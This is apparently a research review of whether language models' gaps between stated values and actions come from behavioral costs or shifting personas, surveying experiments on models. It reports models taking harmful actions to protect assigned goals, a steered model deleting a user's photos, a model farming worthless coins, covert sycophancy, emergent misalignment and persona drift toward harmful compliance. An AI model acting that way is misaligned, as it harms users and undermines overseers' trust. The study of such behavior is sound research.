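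A language model's choices alone can't show whether it is balancing honesty against kindness. Fitting the formula to a table of how often people choose each remark for each star rating would give the same weights as fitting it to the people, though a table has no aims to sacrifice. A language model was trained on a great deal of text by people who were balancing the two, and it could reproduce the results without doing any balancing itself.

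The version of the formula for people also included a small cost for negated remarks, because "not amazing" takes more words than "amazing". Murthy and colleagues dropped that term, the only one that stood for effort, because the language models only had to pick a letter from a list.

### Consequences in the prompt

A prompt can also describe what an act will lead to. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could preserve only by doing harm. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms, which ranged from minor disruptions to 100 deaths. Beforehand, the model had compared goals only with goals and harms only with harms, which gave a scale of importance and a scale of severity. The researchers then predicted its choices with a simple sum:

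log-odds of the harmful choice ≈ a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

This model has the same form as the Rasch model, with importance in place of attitude and severity in place of cost. It explained 56% of the variation in combinations of goal and harm that were left out of the fitting. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised that only to 59%, so the two effects are mostly additive. Fitting a separate number for each goal and each harm raised it to 81%, so the importance and severity scales miss much of the variation that goals and harms can explain. But Jaipersaud and Creager measured severity independently of the choices it had to predict, which avoids the circularity that is a problem in estimates of behavioral cost in people.

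Any loss in these scenarios falls on the people in the story, not on the model, but describing the loss still changes the model's choices in an orderly way. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to look for such an effect inside a model. The researchers state in the prompt that one kind of diagnostic error is costlier than another, then measure how far the model's activations move along a "cost direction" for each patient. If the patients with the largest internal shifts also have the largest changes in the model's answers, the stated cost has registered in activations that affect those answers.

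Stated consequences aren't the only possible costs, though. In 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager embedded the choice in a longer fictional scenario. Qwen chose a harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to issue a command to a software tool. If costs explain this increase, refusing must have become harder, even though the consequences in the prompt were the same.

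### Who takes the place of the person?

The Rasch model compares many people. To apply it to language models, researchers have to decide what counts as one person, and the choice changes what a stable attitude is.

| One "person" is | A stable attitude is one that stays the same | The flattered writer |
|---|---|---|
| A model | in all its conversations and personas | A gap to explain |
| A persona | whenever the model plays that character | A gap only if one persona gave both replies |
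| A conversation | from the first message to the last | No gap, since there were two conversations |

Treating each model as a single person suits anyone deciding whether to release it. But Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report the common objection that a model's behavior varies too much between contexts for one set of desires to describe it. Such variation can make estimates from the Rasch formula misleading. Suppose a model plays two personas equally often, with attitudes of 3 and −1, and that a statement costs −2 and the matching act costs 2, as in the cycling example. The model will make the statement 86% of the time and perform the act 39% of the time. A researcher who assumes the model has a single attitude will estimate it at about −0.2 from the statements and 1.5 from the acts. Neither estimate matches either persona's attitude, even though both personas follow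 the formula exactly.

Treating personas as the people would avoid that problem, and a model can play hundreds of them. Some philosophers think that personas are only projections in the user's mind. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish two versions of the persona view. In one, a persona is the same individual in every conversation where the model adopts it. In the other, a persona lasts only for the part of a single conversation in which the model adopts it, so an attitude could not carry over from one user to the next.

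Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the individual to the thread of a conversation. Conversations are plentiful, but they fit the Rasch model badly because it assumes that, for a given attitude, one act doesn't influence the next. Within a conversation, a language model processes its own earlier answers and may stick to them. Gu and colleagues kept their prompts separate to prevent this, but if each conversation is a separate individual, they asked each individual only one question.

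Asking the model which of these it is won't help, because training can change its answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to take "I" to mean their weights, the current instance, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The cost explanation of the flattered writer requires an attitude that lasts across conversations, so that attitude must belong to the model or to a recurring persona.

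### Is it a mistake to speak of cost at all?

A skeptic could accept all these measurements and still deny that they show a cost to the model. A cost is a loss to somebody, so that somebody must have something at stake. People have limited time and bodies that need looking after, so an hour on a bicycle is an hour they can't spend on anything else. A model ends a conversation with the same parameters it had at the start, and can take part in thousands of others at the same time. Water rarely flows uphill, but we don't conclude that doing so would be a cost to the water, and the skeptic could say the same about things a model rarely does.

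Several writers have questioned whether anything matters to a language model. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn", and withoutwhy applies the line to today's systems in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*. *Large Models of What?* (2024) contrasts language models with people, who use language as part of precarious, embodied lives. *Desire homuncularism* accepts that models have complex representations of the world, but suggests that their goals may be as "thin" as a thermostat's.

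On a functional view, a cost is anything that reliably lowers the probability of an act. The Rasch formula represents it as a number, δ, which psychologists estimate without asking whether the act hurts. This view doesn't require a model to be conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of desire, including those that define it by dispositions to behave, apply to agents built on language models. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), desires are also much easier to attribute to models than consciousness is. The functional view doesn't depend on finding a neuron for loss, either. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that matching internal features to beliefs and desires is too fragile a method unless it is grounded in behavior.

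This reply makes the cost explanation testable, but it is too broad as it stands. Rewording a question can lower the probability of an act, and so can a change of persona. If both count as costs, the persona explanation becomes a special case of the cost explanation, and no experiment could distinguish them.

A cost therefore has to make one act harder without changing the attitude behind it. If the writer's two years of work make the chatbot less candid about this story but no less candid elsewhere, they are a cost. An instruction to be an encouraging friend might make the chatbot less candid about both stories and cakes, and might also make it praise honesty less in general, which looks like a different attitude.

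The formula doesn't always separate a change in costs from a change in attitude, because it depends only on θ − δ. Raising every cost by one point has the same effect as lowering the attitude by one. For example, when Jaipersaud and Creager added a fictional story but still had Qwen answer with a single letter, its choices moved toward refusal by a roughly constant amount, about 7.5 points on the log-odds scale. The story may have raised the cost of every harmful act, or it may have led Qwen to adopt a more cautious character.

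## Do models respond to prices and rewards as the cost explanation predicts?

If acting on a value has a cost, changing that cost should change how often a model acts on the value. Psychologists tested this in drivers by comparing cars with and without a stop/start system. Researchers can test a language model similarly by charging it for an activity it seems to like, or by promising it an outcome it seems to want.

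The Rasch formula also predicts that the same price will lower every model's log-odds of doing an activity by the same amount, even if some models liked the activity more to begin with. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it.

### A fee at the door

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked each of three Claude models what it would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often brought up consciousness and understanding. The researchers then put each model in a virtual hallway with four rooms. One room held 20 letters on the model's favorite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that belittled the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could move freely and open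 any letter, and it replied to each one it opened.

In the fee condition, the model was told after four letters that it had 200 coins and that each entry would now cost 20 coins for the favorite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, it started with no coins and earned 2 coins per entry for the favorite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. Each model went through ten sessions of each condition and ten more in which entry stayed free. The table shows the share of its letters that each model read in its favorite room. A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters there.

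| Model | Free entry | Fee | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Most of these changes go in the direction the cost explanation predicts, but their sizes don't match. The fee lowered Sonnet 4's log-odds of reading a favorite letter by about 1.15 points and Opus 4's by about 0.24, and it didn't lower Sonnet 3.7's at all. Either the same fee was a different cost for each model, or the models don't follow the formula. Some of the difference may also be noise. Opus 4's share ranged from 25% to 56% across its ten free sessions. Sonnet 4's declines are clearly distinguishable from chance, but with so few sessions, neither of Opus 4's two declines is.

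Tagliabue and Dung argue that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 strongly preferred their favorite topics even though entering the room with those topics cost ten times as much as entering the room with the criticism. At those prices, a rational buyer would almost stop choosing the expensive room.

However, it isn't clear that the fee cost the models anything. The models rarely came close to running out of coins, and they had no reason to save them because the coins had no other use. In the eight fee sessions with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins. The models also paid to enter a room, not to read each letter, so one payment gave access to all 20 letters. Sonnet 4 misunderstood this and sometimes paid to enter repeatedly without reading anything, so confusion may explain part of its large decline. The first four letters of each session also came before any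 fee or reward, which matters because Opus 4 read only 11 letters in an average reward session.

The rewards had a strong effect on some models, even though the coins were worthless. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, mostly by walking in and out of the room with the criticism. Opus 4 also discovered in three sessions that it could collect coins without reading. In another session it stopped visiting rooms, writing that it needed to resist the temptation to accumulate coins. Tagliabue and Dung think these differences between models suggest that the letters still mattered to them, because models that cared only about coins would all have behaved like Sonnet 3.7. But a model might also collect coins because it infers from the rising counter that collecting them is the point of the game, since models can use prices and rewards to work out what kind of situation they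 are in, as well as what an act will cost.

### Boring work

A better test requires the model to do the work it chooses. Wang and colleagues offered 20 models the same task in two lengths, one twice as long as the other, and had them complete whichever they chose. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors, and making up joke expansions of acronyms. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

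Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative task that took the same number of tokens. The two rates would be equal if the number of tokens were the only cost. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure could be chance. Among the models that always reason, the more capable ones also tended to choose longer creative tasks, so the extra tokens don't seem to have deterred them from that kind of work.

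This is fairly good evidence for a behavioral cost. Wang and colleagues classified tasks as tedious or creative by their content, without looking at how often models avoided them, so the cost is defined independently of the avoidance it is meant to explain. It is also hard to see why training would have produced this avoidance, since developers train models to do tedious work, which is much of what their customers want.

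The difference grew with capability, which is evidence against the idea that the models were avoiding mistakes rather than tedium. Avoiding mistakes could explain the difference because the models had to sort the lists without showing any working, it is easier to go wrong with 160 words than with 80, and nobody can mark a metaphor wrong. But more capable models make fewer mistakes on such lists, so on this explanation the difference should have shrunk.

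Another result from the same study is closer to the case of the flattered writer. Wang and colleagues had the models choose which of two questions to answer, using 514 Quora-style questions, and estimated how 15 features of a question affected its chance of being chosen. One feature was how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings, so a model would choose it about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical question. All 20 models showed this aversion. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, in which a model avoids conversations where honesty would disappoint, without flattering anyone.

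So an unwelcome truth does count against an option, as the cost explanation of the flattered writer requires. But each model rated the questions itself, and the models agreed only moderately on the ratings. The experiment also measured which questions models avoided, not how honestly they answered. A model could avoid such questions when given a choice and still answer them candidly when asked.

### Buying relief

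Animal researchers sometimes measure suffering by what an animal will do to end it. Lame chickens, for example, eat more of a feed that contains a painkiller. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) adapts this idea to language models. The researchers took a model's average internal activations on sentences about painful situations, such as grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and subtracted its activations on sentences about fear, anger and other things, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. When they added this direction to the activations of models completing bland sentences about drawers and forms, a technique called steering, the models began to write about being worthless and a failure.

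The researchers then gave three steered Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons. One was described as relieving the model's pain. The other either did nothing or did something valuable, such as making the next answer more helpful. In other trials, relief came with a harm, which ranged from a worse next answer to the deletion of a user's photos of their children. A working relief button switched off the steering, while a fake one changed nothing. In another version, the buttons had no descriptions, and the model could learn what they did only by pressing them. After every press, the model saw only the word "Done".

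Some results look as if the models accept harm in exchange for relief. Without steering, the two larger models pressed a harmful relief button in at most 4% of trials. With steering, the model with 32 billion parameters deleted the photos 55% of the time. On the harmful pairs, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 24–72% of trials when it had worked, and in 88–97% when it was fake.

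Further experiments by Tagliabue and colleagues rule out that interpretation:

- When the button only deleted the photos and promised no relief, the 32-billion-parameter model pressed it even more often, 75% of the time.
- When relief was free and the other button did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the same model without steering.
- The difference between working and fake buttons was almost as large when the researchers steered with a random direction (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58 points). The model was responding to whether steering was on, and not to relief from pain.
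- Exploratory tests with unlabeled off-switches found no sign that the model sought relief.

The cost explanation also predicts that a model will press the button less often as the penalty grows, but the 32-billion-parameter model accepted the loss of the photos more often (55% of trials) than a worse next answer (25%). When the researchers asked it which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm.

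The experiment is also limited because the researchers had trained the models beforehand to stop denying that they feel pain, and the effect appeared only in a narrow range of steering strengths. They also mention a separate experiment, by Berg and another researcher, in which models did use a tool to remove a direction for negative states in general, so whether models seek relief remains an open question. But their control with the harmful button is useful for any study that attaches penalties to rewards. A model that accepts a large penalty may not want the reward that comes with it, and researchers can check by removing the reward and seeing whether the model still accepts the penalty.

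### Borrowed prices

The trade-offs a model makes can depend on how the prompt is written. *Cash or Comfort* (2025) had models weigh money against comfort and found that minor changes in wording, such as putting the question in the first person, could change their trade-offs. If comfort has a fixed value to a model, rephrasing the question shouldn't change how much money the model will give up for it. Schwarz's account of human attitudes fits this result better, because if a model forms its evaluation from whatever the prompt brings up, new wording can change that evaluation. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of hotel choices, cites research on larger changes, in which assigning a persona or adding examples to the prompt substantially changed the preferences that models expressed.

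Even a stable response to price may not reveal a model's own attitude. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B made choices involving two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas. The researchers told the models that the two were worth the same but that people tended to treat them differently, so the models had no reason of their own to prefer either. The models still copied the human preference, but less strongly when following it cost more.

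This is what the cost explanation predicts for a weak attitude, but the attitude belonged to the people in the prompt. As with polite remarks, a model could be reproducing a pattern from its training data, and the same could be true of its apparent preference for honesty. The formula would still be useful for predicting what the model does, but an orderly response to prices can't by itself show that the model has an attitude of its own.

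### Working for a reward

If a model's preferences can motivate it to act, it should work harder for an outcome it likes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility rankings for seven models. Most of the ranked outcomes were saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality, or of animals of a given species. The rest were political policies. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that models preferred saving more lives to fewer and elephants to cockroaches. They also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, which developers presumably never intended.

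The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and another for an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models judged which version was better, without seeing what the prompt had promised.

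The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. With a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, that is indistinguishable from a coin toss. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
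| An added appeal stressing the competition's importance and the need to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

These comparisons make the null result hard to dismiss. The judges could tell better work from worse, and the models could produce better work, since a direct appeal improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference, and neither did raising the stakes. The difference in quality was no larger when the outcomes were further apart in a model's ranking, and models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with no promised outcome.

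The models may still have discounted the promise. A better essay saves lives only if it wins, and a model may not expect a sponsor to keep a promise made in a prompt. But the harmful outcomes came with the same kind of promise, and they did make the work worse, so the models evidently took some account of what their work would lead to.

The "world-class" cue only describes the writer the model is supposed to be and offers the model nothing, yet in this experiment it improved the work more than a reward did, as the persona explanation would predict. The direct appeal is harder to assign to either explanation, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model can follow an instruction to do well without any change in its character or preferences.

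### Choosing and trying

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that whether a model's preferences predict its behavior depends on the kind of behavior. They measured how five unnamed leading models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. They derived one ranking from choices between pairs and another by asking the models to rank 36 of the entities in full. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then measured several kinds of behavior in separate conversations.

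When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the ranking implied by each model's advice correlated with the model's own preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. This isn't very surprising, because asking which entity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences.

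Refusals are more informative, since nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models described the donation as a personal decision in almost every refusal involving the most preferred entities, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred ones, where models appealed to neutrality more often.

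But the models did not consistently do better work for rewards they preferred. Slama and colleagues gave them a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, and said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular entity. Two models answered slightly more accurately for entities they preferred, with accuracy in one rising from 88.9% for the least preferred entity to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model showed signs of the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no reliable relationship.

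On harder tasks, which required searching the web, running code or breaking into practice computer systems, preferences had no detectable effect on any of the five. But these tests used only ten entities and 69 tasks, and the researchers acknowledge they could have missed a small effect.

Preferences may also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. Abels and colleagues used models' answers to standard preference questions to predict what the models would do in the last round of economic games. There are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from the models' choices, most consistently in how much money the models ended up with, which is the outcome in these games that most resembles a price.

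The best evidence that models try harder for outcomes they like comes from an appendix to *Value Leakage* (2026). The researchers told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times a model tried before giving up. Two other tools, for listing addresses and checking the balance, failed half the time, which made the setting more realistic. They excluded refusals so that the count would measure persistence rather than compliance.

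Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others. The number of attempts also correlated with how much a model said it liked a donation to that recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100. But when GPT-5.5 could choose the recipient itself, that scenario ranked only ninth of 15 by number of attempts. If liking a recipient were the main reason for persisting, one would expect a model to persist most for a recipient it chose itself.

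### Why a preference might affect persistence but not quality

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may keep their preferences from affecting their work. A model that has learned to do well for every user would do about equally well for a charity it ranks first and one it ranks last. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, a direct appeal produced much better work, so the models weren't already doing their best, and a reward had plenty of room to improve the work too. But training could make the quality of the work depend on what the user asks for, regardless of the consequences.

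Alternatively, persistence may be a series of choices. After each error, the model has to decide whether to try again or stop, and a preference can affect that decision as it affects a choice between two charities. Small differences add up quickly. If a model tries again 80% of the time when sending money to one recipient and 90% of the time when sending it to another, it will make an average of five attempts in the first case and ten in the second. Refusing and picking the shorter of two lists to sort are choices of the same kind.

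Writing a good essay is different because hardly any of the model's thousands of small word choices has an obvious connection to whether elephants or cockroaches will benefit. On this view, a preference affects behavior when the model's options differ in how well they serve that preference. This would explain most of the results without assuming that the preferences are fake. It doesn't easily explain why harmful outcomes made the writing worse. Some of that effect could be reluctance just short of refusal, since the researchers removed only the refusals they could detect.

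That last result suggests another explanation, that models may hold back for outcomes they dislike without trying harder for outcomes they like. Most of the less preferred outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison were still good ones, such as saving fewer lives or a less favored animal. A model that holds back only when an outcome is bad would try as hard for these as for the outcomes it preferred. The same asymmetry could produce the correlation in *Value Leakage*, if models gave up early on recipients they disliked and treated the rest about equally. A correlation across all the recipients can't distinguish this from extra effort for favorites.

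Slama and colleagues also consider that the preferences might be shallow associations from training. In that case, a model would rank one charity above another because its training texts describe that charity more favorably. It would answer comparison questions consistently but would have no motivation to act on that ranking when no comparison was needed. The persistence result counts somewhat against this, because the instruction to send money named one recipient and asked for no comparison. But an association can also affect whether a model retries, since it may more readily continue a story in which someone keeps trying to help a children's hospital than one in which someone keeps trying to pay a disreputable person.

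A chatbot that praises the flattered writer's dull story is choosing between two replies that differ in honesty and in how the writer will feel. It isn't failing to work hard enough, because a candid verdict takes no more skill than a kind one. The failure of rewards to improve essays is therefore not evidence against the cost explanation in this case, and the aversion to unwelcome truths that Wang and colleagues found is modest evidence for it. If the chatbot had instead skimmed the manuscript and missed its faults, its attitude toward honesty could help only by improving how well it read, and there is little evidence so far that a model's preferences can do that.

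## How would shifting personas produce the gap?

A penalty or reward changes what a model stands to lose, but it also changes the text the model responds to. Different text can call up a different persona, which may act differently for reasons unrelated to the penalty or reward. This possibility follows from an idea about language models that predates ChatGPT.

### Simulators and role play

In September 2022, a writer using the name janus published *Simulators*, an essay about models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Most earlier writing on AI safety had assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent with its own goals. janus thought GPT was more like the laws of physics, which apply equally to people with opposing goals and to objects with none. GPT can write a character with any goal, and also the rival who defeats that character. janus called the model a simulator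 and its characters simulacra, and argued that we can't infer the model's goals from a character's goals.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this to chatbots. They added that a chatbot doesn't choose its role in advance, and compared it to a player in a game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the other player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final reply, it may name a different object. Similarly, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and later messages narrow the range or change it. They conclude that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down" and that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

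Both works are mainly about models before post-training. Today's chatbots have had a great deal of post-training, so it is unclear how much of this account still applies to them.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model treats post-training as a series of inferences about one character. Pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the "Assistant" who speaks in a dialogue with a user, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Suppose a helpful character would give the rewarded reply 80% of the time and a rude one 20% of the time. That example multiplies the odds of the helpful character over the rude one by four. After many examples, most of the probability is on helpful, knowledgeable characters.

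This explains why a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program may well be malicious. Training on the same examples didn't have this wider effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code, since someone who writes it on request is only following instructions.

Later work supports the claim that personas come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early in pretraining and found that they still steered the model after post-training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides weaker support. It found the relevant structure in a model before any harmful training, but that model had already been through ordinary post-training, which could have created that structure.

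Shifting personas could produce the say-do gap because post-training leaves a distribution over personas. Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the Assistant is the same single persona in every context. The conversation provides further evidence about who is speaking, and enough of it can outweigh the training. For instance, if a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the model may infer that this Assistant complies with everything.

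Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas account for everything a chatbot does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to play, and its choices could serve a goal that none of the personas has. They are also unsure whether the account will still hold as post-training grows, though substantial growth in 2025 did not make it noticeably less useful to them.

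### The gap as a mixture

The persona explanation can be written as a formula:

P(act | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(act | persona)

For each persona, the formula multiplies the chance that the context calls up that persona by the chance that the persona performs the act, then adds the products together. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It presents its version of the formula as a description of what a model does, so the model need not have separate internal parts for the two steps.

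A questionnaire and a task are different contexts, so they can elicit different personas, and a gap can appear even if every persona is sincere. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the denial would be honest because Bob doesn't know.

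*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior when making decisions in the first person, giving advice and carrying out tasks. The questionnaire scores differed from the behavior by an average of 22.7 percentage points. But behavior also varied between settings, with an average of 23.4 points between the highest and lowest of four. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a range across four settings is naturally wider than a difference between two numbers. Still, the questionnaire seems to be one of several contexts that produce different behavior.

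The largest gap was in the tendency to act rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios. This fits poorly with the trade-off explanation, under which models should claim more self-control than they show. A model would produce this gap if it answered the questionnaire as a typical human would and the scenarios as the Assistant.

### A trade-off that nobody makes

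The same formula can produce what looks like a response to cost. Suppose a model can play two personas, a principled one that acts on a value 95% of the time and an indifferent one that does so 5% of the time. With no price mentioned, it plays the principled persona 90% of the time, so the chance that it acts on the value is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

Now the prompt mentions a large price. This makes the conversation read like a business negotiation, and the principled persona's share drops to 30%:

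0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

If smaller prices have smaller effects on the shares, the result is a smooth curve.

| Price mentioned | Principled persona's share | Chance of acting on the value | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 86% | 1.8 |
| Small | 0.7 | 68% | 0.8 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Large | 0.3 | 32% | −0.8 |

Neither persona weighed the price, and each acted on the value as often as before. But a researcher who saw only the prices and the model's behavior could fit the Rasch formula and conclude that the large price added about 2.6 points of behavioral cost. A single persona that did weigh the price could produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

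A price could plausibly bring out a different persona, since the coin counter in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment may have made the session look like a game.

A trade-off may also have taken place earlier, during training. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to select whichever persona a given user finds engaging, even if no persona aims to keep users engaged. Similarly, post-training that rewards pleasing the user could teach a chatbot to play an encouraging friend for a hopeful writer. Training would then have favored approval over honesty in selecting the friend, even though the friend itself wouldn't be sacrificing honesty for approval.

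### What the persona explanation rules out

People who accept the persona explanation can disagree about whether the model or its characters have attitudes. The most radical position is that neither does. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this, since they deny that the simulator has preferences and hold that its characters only appear to have them. If they are right, behavioral cost can't help explain the gap, because there would be no attitude to act on.

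A coin-flip experiment counts against this position. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model favored the outcome the Assistant prefers, whereas the same model before post-training usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

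Post-training therefore did more than determine which persona speaks for the Assistant, because the Assistant's preferences also affected what the model wrote for somebody else. This pattern looks like an attitude as the Campbell paradigm defines it, which is just a lasting tendency to favor something, though one can still call it a statistical habit.

A more moderate position is that each persona has its own attitudes. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utility rankings for 15 assigned characters and the default Assistant. The model as a whole may then have no stable attitude toward honesty, but a persona that values honesty can still find it harder to be honest with some people than with others. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by making the chance of an act in their version of the formula depend on the context as well as the persona.

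Suppose mentioning a price adds one point of behavioral cost for both personas in the example above. The principled persona then acts on the value 87% of the time instead of 95%, and the indifferent one 2% instead of 5%. If the personas' shares stay the same, the model's overall rate falls from 86% to 79%. If the price also lowers the principled persona's share from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate falls to 53%. Most of the drop from 86% to 53% comes from the change of persona, but part of it is a real trade-off.

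On the mildest view, the model nearly always speaks as the Assistant and occasionally slips into another persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe post-training as keeping the other personas available but giving the Assistant a privileged place. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models' internal representations also set the Assistant apart. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use a formula like the one above for pretrained models but think it describes chatbots poorly. Developers want a chatbot to have one consistent voice, so they train it until its personality hardly depends on the context.

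If that is right, persona shifts can explain only small gaps. When each persona acts on a value equally often in both contexts, the gap can't be larger than the share of probability that moves between personas. In the example with the large price, the rate fell by 54 points and the principled persona's share by 60. Persona shifts could explain all of the average 37-point shift that Gu and colleagues found in GPT-4.1 only if at least 37% of the probability moved between personas, which is much more than an occasional slip. If the Assistant is dominant, most of this gap must therefore come from something within the Assistant, and behavioral cost is an obvious candidate.

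### Leaving the Assistant

Researchers can measure how far context moves a model between personas. The most direct evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions chosen to bring out differences, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the replies in which it took on the role, and did the same for its ordinary replies as the Assistant.

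In all three models, the characters differed most along a line that ran from fantastical figures to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was almost at the professional end. The researchers subtracted the average of the other characters from the Assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which measures how Assistant-like a model's current state is.

Steering along this axis changes who the model claims to be. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but it described being born in São Paulo when steered away from the Assistant.

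Lu and colleagues then found that ordinary conversation can move a model away from the Assistant, even when the model hasn't been told to play a character. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under study stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

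This movement affects behavior too. In another experiment, models first answered a harmless question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model went along with the request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The link is only moderate, partly because distance from the Assistant doesn't identify the new persona. For example, a demon is more harmful than an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

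The researchers also kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical Assistant level. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four standard tests. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, the result is good evidence that leaving the Assistant's usual range causes some of the harm.

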